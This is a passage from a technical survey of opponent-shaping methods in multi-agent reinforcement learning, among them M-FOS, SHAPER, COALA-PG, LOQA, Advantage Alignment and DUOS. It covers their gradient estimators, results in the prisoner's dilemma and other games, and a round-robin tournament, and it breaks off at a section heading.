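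Not knowing the payoffs is more serious. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that look identical to the optimizer and differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. Watching the learner does not solve the problem, because such a learner can behave in ways that conceal its payoffs.

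Partial knowledge of the learning rule removes this obstacle in some cases. Zhang and colleagues show that the optimizer can work out the learner's payoffs if the learner has two actions and always moves towards higher payoff, or if it uses mirror ascent, a generalisation of gradient ascent, with known settings. The optimizer spends a vanishing share of the rounds estimating the payoffs, then commits to a mixed strategy with a safety margin for estimation errors.

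The guarantee is weaker against several opponents. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The paper proves a replacement guarantee, which assumes that the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium, where their choices can depend on a shared signal.

### When the access is real

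Needing inside knowledge of the opponent is less of a problem when one party trains all the agents. Foerster and colleagues mention a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator periodically retrains the policies on data from the road and redeploys them. That operator would have every car's parameters, rewards and update schedule.

An operator with that much control could train the cars directly for their combined reward, so shaping seems unnecessary unless the agents will later meet outsiders. Agents trained on the combined reward may cooperate unconditionally, and a selfish stranger could exploit them. Zhao and colleagues' POLA-DiCE agents cooperated with each other but defected against the scripted defector. Full access during training can therefore help produce a policy that needs no access afterwards, although that policy no longer calculates how a new opponent will learn.

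Agents can also have real access to each other's parameters because their code is open. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* studies agents that can see each other's parameters and predict each other's decisions. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, each agent must act without looking at the other at least 0.1% of the time.

Transparency makes shaping possible even in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA normally has no influence. If agent 1 copies agent 2's predicted move with probability m and otherwise ignores it, the slope of agent 2's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating changes from −1 to 2m − 1. Agent 2 therefore does better by cooperating when m exceeds one half. In the experiments, LOLA and SOS agents robustly learned to cooperate this way, while naive learners defected.

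The same access led to much worse results in the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Each agent tried to steer the other's learning towards its own preferred outcome, and in some runs both ended up driving straight, the worst result for both.

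## Can an agent shape others without differentiating through their learning?

An agent can shape an opponent without calculating the derivative of a learning step. One group of methods treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns high returns over many updates. Another group assumes that the opponent already acts on its expected returns, so the agent only has to influence those returns. Both approaches avoid LOLA's mixed second derivative but are still subject to noise.

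### Treating the opponent's learning as part of the environment

M-FOS, the long-horizon method of Lu and colleagues, turns shaping into a *meta-game* in which each move is a whole episode of the original game:

- The meta-state is the pair of policies that the players have just used, θ₁(m) and θ₂(m).
- The meta-action is agent 1's choice of policy for the next episode.
- The reward is agent 1's return in that episode.
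- Between episodes, the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.

A *meta-policy* μ with parameters ω chooses the meta-actions. Agent 1 trains it to maximise the total return over the opponent's whole learning run, or lifetime:

J(ω) = E[V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + … + V₁(θ₁(M), θ₂(M))]

In the small games M was 100, which gives a meta-policy time to offer an incentive and later withdraw it.

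The probability of a particular lifetime is a product of the meta-policy's choices and the opponent's updates. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the meta-policy's terms contain ω, so

∇J = E[ (total return) × Σ ∇log μ(θ₁(m+1) | θ₁(m), θ₂(m); ω) ]

The opponent's learning rule does not appear in the gradient estimate, just as the environment's rules do not appear in the ordinary score-function estimator, so the learning rule can be unknown or discontinuous. An agent that varies its offers at random against the earlier opponent, which helps only when an incentive exceeds 0.4, will sometimes pass that threshold and see the result.

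Lu and colleagues trained meta-policies with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps the best. They reported whichever did better. In the small games, the meta-policy took the opponent's exact probabilities as input, so the agent did not need to know the opponent's learning rule but still needed to see its policy. In the Coin Game, the agent saw only the play.

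M-FOS needs many simulated lifetimes to train. One PPO batch contained 4,096 of them, with about 410,000 opponent updates in total. An agent that meets a real opponent gets one lifetime and cannot restart it. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS afresh against each kind of learner in each game.

### What M-FOS agents learned

Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2 per round. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner took one gradient step after each switch and never adapted in time.

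Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent without this lag. That opponent had access to M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had learned a close approximation of *zero-determinant extortion*, a class of fixed strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. These strategies enforce a linear relationship between the two players' scores that favours the extorter.

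In the Coin Game, one network played while a second processed the latest batch of episodes and produced a vector that adjusted the first network's behaviour. Each lifetime had 16 episodes of 16 moves, and the naive learner used PPO.

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and PPO | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| M-FOS and PPO | 44.26 | −24.62 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 20.56 | 20.56 |

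M-FOS scored more than twice as much when exploiting a naive learner as when playing another M-FOS agent, but the two players' combined score was 20 instead of 41.

When two M-FOS agents train together, the original problem returns in the meta-game, where each is an ordinary learner and the result depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each agent only with naive learners, then slowly lowered the share of naive partners to zero. After this *meta-self-play*, pairs averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma and mostly played tit-for-tat. Neither agent models the other's learning rule, so the method avoids the infinite regress of higher-order LOLA.

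### Noise over a whole lifetime

M-FOS needs only first derivatives, but it has to determine which of many choices caused a reward that may arrive dozens of episodes later (the *credit assignment* problem).

Suppose an agent makes a 50–50 choice at the start of a lifetime, one option raises the total return by 1 point, and every later round adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient of the expected return with respect to the log odds of that option is 0.25. The table shows how many lifetimes a score-function estimate needs before its standard error falls to the size of the gradient.

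| Rounds in a lifetime | Standard deviation of one estimate | Lifetimes needed | Rounds played in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| 10,000 | 50 | 40,000 | 400 million |

The number of lifetimes needed grows in proportion to their length, and each one takes longer to play, so total play time grows with the square of the length. A value function that predicts later rewards can remove only the predictable part of the noise.

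### SHAPER combines two kinds of memory

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, argue that a shaper needs to remember both *history* and *context*. History is what has happened in the current episode, which tit-for-tat requires. Context is how the opponent has changed between episodes. M-FOS uses a separate network for each, while SHAPER, the method they propose, uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes and resets it only when a new lifetime begins.

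Opponents usually learn from a batch of parallel games, but each copy of SHAPER's memory tracks only one game. SHAPER can therefore mix each copy's memory with the average over the batch. Khan and colleagues found that this averaging helped M-FOS in some games, but that SHAPER usually didn't need it.

Evolution strategies train SHAPER by perturbing the network's parameters and favouring the perturbations that yield more reward over a lifetime. This avoids assigning credit to thousands of separate actions, but the search becomes harder as the number of parameters grows.

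Their largest tests place matrix games in a grid world. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when one agent catches another in a beam, their tokens determine how they play the matrix game. The table gives the shaping agent's reward per episode, then the naive learner's, averaged over 100 runs. The Good Shepherd is a simpler method from 2022 whose agent has no memory of the episode or the lifetime.

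| Method | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma in a grid | Matching pennies in a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Changing only how M-FOS was trained doubled its reward in the grid version of the dilemma, which fits the argument about long lifetimes. The Good Shepherd, whose agent has no memory, did best in the Coin Game, so a high score there does not show that an agent has tracked its opponent's learning. Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is inadequate for studying shaping over long interactions.

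### COALA-PG gives credit for a whole batch

Policy gradients can still work over long lifetimes, according to Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, if the agent accounts for how its opponent uses batches. Like SHAPER, their agent has one network that remembers the whole lifetime. Their learning rule, COALA-PG, multiplies the score of each action by

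(1/B) × [rest of this episode's reward in the same game + later episodes' reward in all B games]

where B is the number of parallel games in the opponent's batch. It then adds up these products over all actions in all games.

Suppose agent 1 gives up one point now through a generous act that would raise its later reward by 3 points if the opponent learned from that game alone. In a batch of 100 games, the act contributes only a hundredth of the opponent's update, so agent 1 gains 0.03 points in each later game, or 3 points across all 100. Averaged over the batch, the loss is 0.01 and the gain is 0.03, so COALA-PG favours the act. An agent that follows only its own game compares a loss of 1 with a gain of 0.03 and learns to be selfish.

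Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS's update has a similar bias towards the current episode. They prove that their own update is unbiased: averaged over enough lifetimes, it equals the true gradient of the average lifetime return. The proof covers opponents that learn from small, noisy batches, because the agent experiences their actual updates. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose between differentiating the opponent's expected step and differentiating its sampled step, a choice on which Liu and colleagues disagree with Vuorio and colleagues.

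An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Any random variation in later rewards that all B games share, such as the effect of an unusually stubborn opponent, enters the sum once for every game. To reduce noise, Meulemans and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which relies on a learned value function and can reintroduce some bias.

In tests on the prisoner's dilemma with large recurrent networks and sampled play, COALA-PG agents shaped naive learners into cooperating early in a lifetime and exploited them towards the end. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. The original M-FOS tests used small games with exact returns and only five probabilities to set, so the bias may matter less there.

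COALA-PG also did better in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which apples grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a river. Each player prefers to harvest while the other cleans, and can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to clean more and zap less. The naive learners earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods, even though they did most of the cleaning. Each of these results comes from five runs.

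### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why agents that learn to exploit others can end up cooperating. An extortionate policy makes cooperation the other player's best reply. When two extorters keep learning against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The agents have to learn extortion first, which requires partners whose learning they can observe. In exact-gradient experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, groups of only shaping agents stayed in mutual defection, while mixed groups of shaping agents and naive learners reached cooperation. This explains why gradually removing the naive partners worked for M-FOS. It also means that cooperation between shapers depends on whom they trained with, so the designer has to choose a suitable population.

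The same account changes the explanation of LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the other player's current policy. With few look-ahead steps, the simulated learner stays close to that policy, so each agent responds partly to another shaper and partly to a learner it can influence. As the number of steps grows, the simulated learner moves away from the real policy, until only the incentive to extort remains. When Meulemans and colleagues ran LOLA-DiCE with exact gradients, pairs cooperated at short look-aheads and did badly at long ones. A policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps extorted a new naive learner, so these agents had been trying to extort each other and had not simply given up on cooperation. A longer horizon can therefore make gradient-based shaping worse between two shapers, even without noise.

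### Opponents that adapt within one episode

Naive learners may not be necessary if agents can adapt without changing their parameters. Sequence models do this through *in-context learning*, responding to patterns in what they have seen so far. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five randomly chosen probabilities, without being told which kind of partner it faced.

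The agents learned to cooperate with each other. This happened both with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and with a new one that uses the sequence model to predict how a game will continue. The predictive version picks an action in proportion to

(model's predicted probability of the action) × exp(β × estimated return)

then retrains the model on the resulting games. A larger β makes the agent favour high returns more strongly.

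Removing the random fixed partners from training led to mutual defection instead. So did telling the agent who its partner was, which meant it no longer had to infer this from the partner's moves. Other agents can't shape an agent that has no reason to infer who its partner is and adapt.

Weis and colleagues then tested the steps of this explanation separately. An agent trained only against random fixed policies learned to find a good reply to each of them within an episode. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained together, both became more cooperative within and across episodes. Each result comes from ten runs.

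In this design, agents shape each other through ordinary decentralised training, without simulating a learning run or modelling the opponent's learning rule. The design still needs varied partners, and the experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma, where five numbers can describe many different strategies. Influence within an episode is also narrower than influence over what another agent permanently learns.

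### Shaping between language models

In the 2025 study by Garcia Segura and colleagues, language models changed what other language models learned. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives a shaper the latest pair of moves and a running count of each outcome as text. The counts replace SHAPER's recurrent memory, which transformer-based language models lack.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each chose its move by producing a single token. A trial had five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its parameters with PPO after every episode, and the shaper updated only after the whole trial. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average rewards per round.

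| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Naive pairs settled on hares in 90% of runs, but the shaper led its partner to the better outcome every time. In the last game, the shaper received extra reward for mutual cooperation, so its success shows that shaping can produce cooperation when the shaper is rewarded for it, but not that self-interest leads to cooperation.

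In the dilemma, the opponent kept cooperating for 0.10 points per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. The opponent had probably almost stopped trying defection, so its sampled games no longer showed that defection scored higher. A player that explored more would be harder to exploit this way.

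Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper earned at least 3.95 against all of them. Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves did not produce the effect, so training over several opponent updates mattered. The shaper did not need access to the opponent's parameters or rewards. But it had to be trained separately for each game, and the study covers only one small model and five two-move games in which the players did not talk to each other.

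### LOQA assumes that opponents follow their returns

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulated lifetimes by making an assumption about the opponent's behaviour. An action's *Q-value* is the return a player can expect after taking it. LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses action b in situation s with probability

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where the sum covers all its possible actions. Agent 1 can influence these probabilities because the opponent's return depends on how agent 1 will respond.

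Suppose an opponent values cooperation and defection equally, so this formula predicts that it will cooperate half the time. If agent 1 retaliates more often and lowers the value of defection by 0.4, the predicted chance of cooperation rises to 60%.

LOQA adds a shaping term to the usual policy gradient:

E[ Σₜ A₁(t) (∇₁log π₁(aₜ) + ∇₁log π̂₂(bₜ)) ]

A₁(t) is agent 1's advantage in round t, or how much better than average that round's joint move was for agent 1. When the opponent's move helped agent 1, the shaping term changes agent 1's later behaviour so that the move also gives the opponent a higher return. This requires the first derivative of the opponent's return with respect to agent 1's parameters.

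The formula also removes the short horizon, though only roughly. In the example, a naive learner with a step size of 0.1 would need about 40 updates to reach 60% cooperation, a level LOQA predicts directly. The naive learner would then keep moving towards full cooperation, but LOQA's modelled opponent stays at 60%. LOQA's predictions can therefore be wrong about both how fast an opponent responds and where it ends up. The size of the predicted response also depends on the units of reward, so doubling every payoff would raise the 60% to 69%.

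LOQA needs the opponent's rewards but not its policy parameters or step size. In the experiments, the agents also used the opponent's Q-value estimates, though Aghajohari and colleagues note that an agent could learn these itself. The formula works only when the set of possible actions is limited, and LOQA may fail against an opponent that does not act on its expected returns.

Noise remained a problem even without second derivatives. The basic score-function estimator performed poorly, so Aghajohari and colleagues used Loaded DiCE, with a discount of 0.9 on distant dependencies in the Coin Game.

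LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. If training went on too long, they cooperated so consistently that they no longer saw defections and became less likely to punish them. In the Coin Game on the usual three-by-three grid, pairs of LOQA agents averaged a reward of about 0.30 per move, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation. The agents also lost little to a player that took every coin.

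Larger grids make retaliation harder to learn, because an agent needs more moves to reach a coin. Aghajohari and colleagues set a strict standard for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation. All three LOQA runs met it on grids up to six by six, and two of three met it on the seven-by-seven grid. POLA and M-FOS never met it on grids larger than three by three. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because the researchers enlarged its batches for these tests but kept the other methods at their published settings.

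### Advantage Alignment multiplies two players' advantages

LOQA's shaping term can be simplified further. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the same assumption about the opponent, with a setting β for how strongly it follows its returns. They take three steps:

1. They replace log π̂₂ with βQ₂, ignoring the sum in the denominator.
2. They write the slope of Q₂ as a sum over agent 1's later actions, each weighted by agent 2's advantage in that round.
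3. They regroup the terms so that each of agent 1's actions stands next to everything that happened before it.

The result is a normal policy gradient in which a modified advantage replaces agent 1's own:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] A₂(t)

The sum runs over all earlier rounds k, and γ is the usual discount. The bracket measures how well things have gone for agent 1 so far, and A₂(t) measures how good the current joint move is for agent 2. Multiplying them gives four cases:

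| Agent 1's past | Effect of the current move on agent 2 | Added push on agent 1's action |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Helps | More likely |
| Better than average | Hurts | Less likely |
| Worse than average | Helps | Less likely |
| Worse than average | Hurts | More likely |

Agent 1 thus learns to reward agent 2 when the interaction has gone well and to punish it when the interaction has gone badly. This gives agent 2 an incentive because its earlier move led to the situation in which agent 1 now acts, so a reward now makes that earlier move more valuable to agent 2.

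The earlier worked LOLA step shows the same effect. Both players cooperate half the time whatever happened before, so a round is worth −1.5 on average. Agent 1's cooperation has an advantage of −0.5 for itself and +1 for agent 2. If agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, agent 1's advantage there averaged +1, and if agent 2 defected, it averaged −1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.96, agent 1's modified advantage for cooperating is:

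| Agent 2's last move | Own advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.50 | +0.92 | +0.42 |
| Defected | −0.50 | −0.92 | −1.42 |

Agent 1 therefore moves towards tit-for-tat, as it does under LOLA. The push to reward cooperation outweighs the opposing push only if β is above 0.54, so the agent needs a suitable β, much as LOLA needs a suitable look-ahead rate.

These figures are averages, and a single game is much noisier. Advantages from older rounds average zero in this example, but over a long game they give the bracket a standard deviation of about 3.8. The informative part, from the latest round, has a magnitude of only 0.96, so the agent has to average over many games to find out which past events its partner was responsible for.

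Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term also multiplies the two players' advantages, under a restrictive condition on how parameters encode the policy. They also prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so the method does not push players away from any equilibrium, including bad ones such as mutual defection.

Advantage Alignment takes little more compute than ordinary policy-gradient training and, unlike LOQA, works with continuous actions. It needs an estimate of the opponent's advantages, and therefore the opponent's rewards. It also assumes that the opponent keeps learning to increase its own return.

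### Results in larger environments

Duque and colleagues tested their method on a bargaining game in which two players bid between 0 and 5 for items that they value differently. Each player's share of an item depends on its bid relative to the other's. Suppose one item is worth 5 to the first player and 1 to the second, and another is worth 1 to the first and 5 to the second. If both players bid 5 for both items, each gets 3.0 points. If each bids 5 for its preferred item and 1 for the other, each gets 4.3. If only one player bids 5 for both, it gets 4.7 and the other gets 2.7.

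PPO agents bid high on everything. When trained on the sum of both players' rewards, they cooperated with each other but let selfish agents exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted players who always bid high. Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's value function, so the researchers made the players' valuations public to keep the comparison fair.

Commons Harvest was a harder test, in which seven agents see part of an orchard as raw pixels. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy harvesting destroys the supply. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two players that exploit it. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained selfish baseline scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment training runs averaged 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. A typical Advantage Alignment run may do worse.

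Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the method to InvestESG, a simulated economy that runs for 100 years. Companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. With more than two players, the modified advantage adds up the other players' advantages:

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] Σ Aⱼ(t)

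where the last sum covers every player j except i.

The original simulation was not much of a dilemma. Total wealth and spending on climate risk barely changed even when investors cared almost only about environmental scores. The researchers therefore multiplied the effectiveness of that spending by 70, which produced a clear difference between selfish and socially minded investors. Their results describe this altered economy and are not forecasts for climate policy.

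In the altered version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, even when the PPO investors received rewards for environmental scores. Its companies reached the same final climate risk with less spending because they shared the cost and spent mainly when risk was rising. PPO companies with no environmental incentive spent erratically and too much. At least part of the gain therefore came from better timing and coordination, not from persuading selfish companies to contribute more.

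The method also kept its performance as the economy grew to ten agents. PPO agents trained on everyone's summed rewards stopped finding the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. The researchers suggest that summed rewards make it hard to tell which agent caused what, which is again a credit assignment problem.

Their explanation for the method's success makes it less clear that the method counts as opponent shaping. While agents improve, their value functions lag behind and underestimate future rewards. Most moves then look better than average, so the bracket in the formula is positive even if no other agent has helped. As a result, each agent gives extra weight to the others' interests early in training. This effect fades once the value functions catch up, and it would not exist if they were perfect. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from this estimation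 error rather than from any influence on how others learn.

The training setup leaves the same doubt, because the agents never had to influence a company that learned by a different rule. All companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another. This sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable but hurt PPO, so the study compared each method in its better form.

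## How do the methods compare when they play each other?

Many results for opponent shaping come from agents that play copies of themselves or a naive learner. In a round-robin tournament, every method plays every other, so a shaping agent also meets opponents it was not designed for. LOLA did well in a 2017 tournament, and in 2026 a version of it finished level with a much newer method in four small games. That version used exact derivatives, so the 2026 tournament tested LOLA's short horizon and its assumptions about opponents, but not the effect of noisy derivative estimates.

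### Earlier tournaments

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament between LOLA with exact derivatives and four older learning algorithms, none of which used opponent shaping. The four were two Q-learners, policy hill-climbing, and "Win or Learn Fast", whose learning rate depends on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies it finished near the middle, with differences within the margin of error.

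Foerster and colleagues suspected that an opponent using global search instead of gradients might exploit LOLA. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found such an opponent by training M-FOS, their long-horizon method, with a genetic algorithm. It averaged −0.73 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, against LOLA's −2.09. When they trained M-FOS with PPO instead, the two methods tied at about −1.02 each.

The results in Chicken depended on which agent started driving straight first. LOLA did so after a single update and beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it won by 0.50 to −1.50. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, in a game where a crash scores −100.

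Cooijmans and colleagues repeated some of these matches in 2023 with what they describe as the same setup, but their LOLA pairs averaged −1.64 in Chicken. They also found that Lu and colleagues' earlier tournament had mistakenly treated the two roles in matching pennies as interchangeable, although the players want opposite outcomes. Cooijmans and colleagues' own long-horizon method, MeVa, beat LOLA in matching pennies but narrowly lost to it in the prisoner's dilemma (−1.15 to −1.03) and in Chicken (−0.23 to 0.14).

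### DUOS learns its update rule

Lee and colleagues ran the 2026 tournament to test their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). DUOS starts with a random policy and updates it after every match using a learned rule, which is a neural network.

In a matrix game, the network receives data on the five situations that a one-memory policy distinguishes. The data include how often each situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated there, and DUOS's own chance of cooperating and average reward. The network also receives DUOS's payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier matches. For each situation, it raises or lowers the log odds of cooperating by less than 1. DUOS has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule during play.

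To train the network, Lee and colleagues add random noise to each change it proposes and see how the rest of the lifetime goes. The gradient estimate is

(G − b) ∇log π(ỹ)

where ỹ is the noisy change, π(ỹ) is its probability density and G is the weighted return from later matches. The baseline b is the average of G over three other lifetimes that began with the same policies. Suppose the network proposes a change of 0.2 and the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.3, turns it into 0.5. The slope of the log density with respect to the proposal is then 0.3/0.09, or about 3.3. If G beats the baseline by 0.1, the estimate is +0.33, so training raises the proposal.

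This *likelihood-ratio* gradient is the score-function estimator applied to policy changes instead of moves. It doesn't differentiate through any player's learning, so it needs no second derivatives of the return and no products of Jacobians. But G still contains all the random variation in the rest of the lifetime. Each training step uses 128 lifetimes for every type of opponent.

DUOS first trains against copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%) and players that almost always choose the same action (20%). Six further rounds add *exploiters*, opponents trained to earn as much as possible against the current rule. In matching pennies, these extra rounds reduced a new exploiter's advantage from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

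### Unequal information

The tournament consisted of four matrix games and the Coin Game. In the matrix games, each pair of trained agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match and learning between matches. The methods played with different information:

| Method | Information used in the matrix games |
|---|---|
| DUOS | Its own payoffs and the moves in each match |
| SHAPER | Its own history of play |
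| M-FOS | The opponent's actual policy |
| LOLA and POLA variants | Both players' payoffs and a model fitted to the opponent's moves |
| Naive learner | The opponent's actual policy and exact gradients |

The LOLA and POLA variants calculated exact returns from their fitted models, so they avoided the noise of sampled second derivatives. They also assumed that every opponent was a naive learner. When LOLA played the naive learner, both this assumption and its look-ahead rate were correct. DUOS, however, played a naive learner that learned faster than any it had trained against.

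### Results in the matrix games

A method's score is its average reward against the other methods. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. The table leaves out three entrants that played only some of the matrix games, although the rescaling included their scores.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Mean |
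|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.849 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | 0.659 | 0.350 | 0.690 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 0.641 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.557 |
| POLA variant | 0.386 | 0.708 | 0.005 | 0.925 | 0.506 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.414 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. LOLA averaged 1.96 points per round, behind DUOS (2.18) but slightly ahead of SHAPER (1.94) and M-FOS (1.91). M-FOS scored far more than LOLA against the naive learner, 3.88 points to 2.90, but LOLA did better than M-FOS against most of the other entrants. Without the matches against the naive learner, LOLA averaged 1.83, SHAPER 1.72 and M-FOS 1.63. A one-step gradient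 method can therefore compete with long-horizon methods in a small dilemma where it knows the payoffs and has exact derivatives.

LOLA's tie with SHAPER over all four games is weaker evidence because it depends on Chicken. All seven entrants in that game scored between 1.34 and 1.56 points per round, so rescaling turned LOLA's lead of 0.14 points over SHAPER into a gap of 0.66. Over the other three games, SHAPER's rescaled score averaged 0.84 and LOLA's averaged 0.63. In matching pennies, LOLA lost on average to every opponent, including the naive learner.

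The rescaled scores also depend on which methods take part. When Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to Chicken, the naive learner's reward fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its rescaled score rose from 0.196 to 0.868. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained against naive learners, which give way. When they played each other or DUOS, they kept driving straight and mostly crashed.

DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It lost each of those six by less than 0.3 points per round, and the ranking depends on points earned, not pairings won. DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Chicken tournament without SHAPER, a version trained on Chicken earned 2.11 points instead of 1.81 but finished third instead of first, because it gave way to aggressive opponents and so raised their scores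 more than its own.

### Playing against copies

Lee and colleagues separately scored matches between copies of the same method, again rescaling each game's scores to between 0 and 1. They left out matching pennies because it is zero-sum.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 1.000 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.554 | – |
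| SHAPER | 0.327 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| M-FOS | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.970 | 0.774 |
| POLA variant | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.782 | – |
| Naive learner | 0.031 | 0.848 | 0.101 | 0.900 |

SHAPER came second among the methods that played all five games in the main tournament, but last in self-play. DUOS came first in both. When two copies of DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and DUOS agents from different training runs learned to cooperate in much the same way.

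DUOS's training explains part of this lead. When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, each copy received credit for the average of the two rewards, which encourages cooperation directly. The M-FOS entrant had trained only against naive learners. A version that gradually switched to playing other M-FOS agents during training scored 1.03 on the same scale in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly above DUOS.

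LOLA's tournament score of 0.428 is an average over all 50 matches from a random start, whereas the near-complete cooperation reported in 2017 describes the end of training. An agent that took 30 matches to reach cooperation would therefore score poorly in the tournament, even if it cooperated from then on.

### Freezing DUOS's policy

A high score against a naive learner does not prove that an agent shaped the learner, since a good fixed strategy might have scored as well. Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS shaped a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players cooperated about half the time at first, but by the last match the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.

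They then repeated each lifetime with the same naive learner, starting from the same policy. This time DUOS played its final policy from the first match and never changed it.

| In the prisoner's dilemma | DUOS adapts | DUOS frozen at its final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
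| Naive learner's reward per round, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

When trained against the final policy alone, the learner mostly learned to defect. It cooperated with the adapting DUOS because the sequence of earlier policies had shaped its learning. The learner got 0.90 points per round, but always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

The test rules out only one fixed policy. A naive learner might also have learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, though DUOS would then have earned at most about 3 points per round in the long run. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the test against other shapers, so it's unclear how much of DUOS's success against those opponents came from the same kind of sequence.

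### Some methods failed reproduction checks

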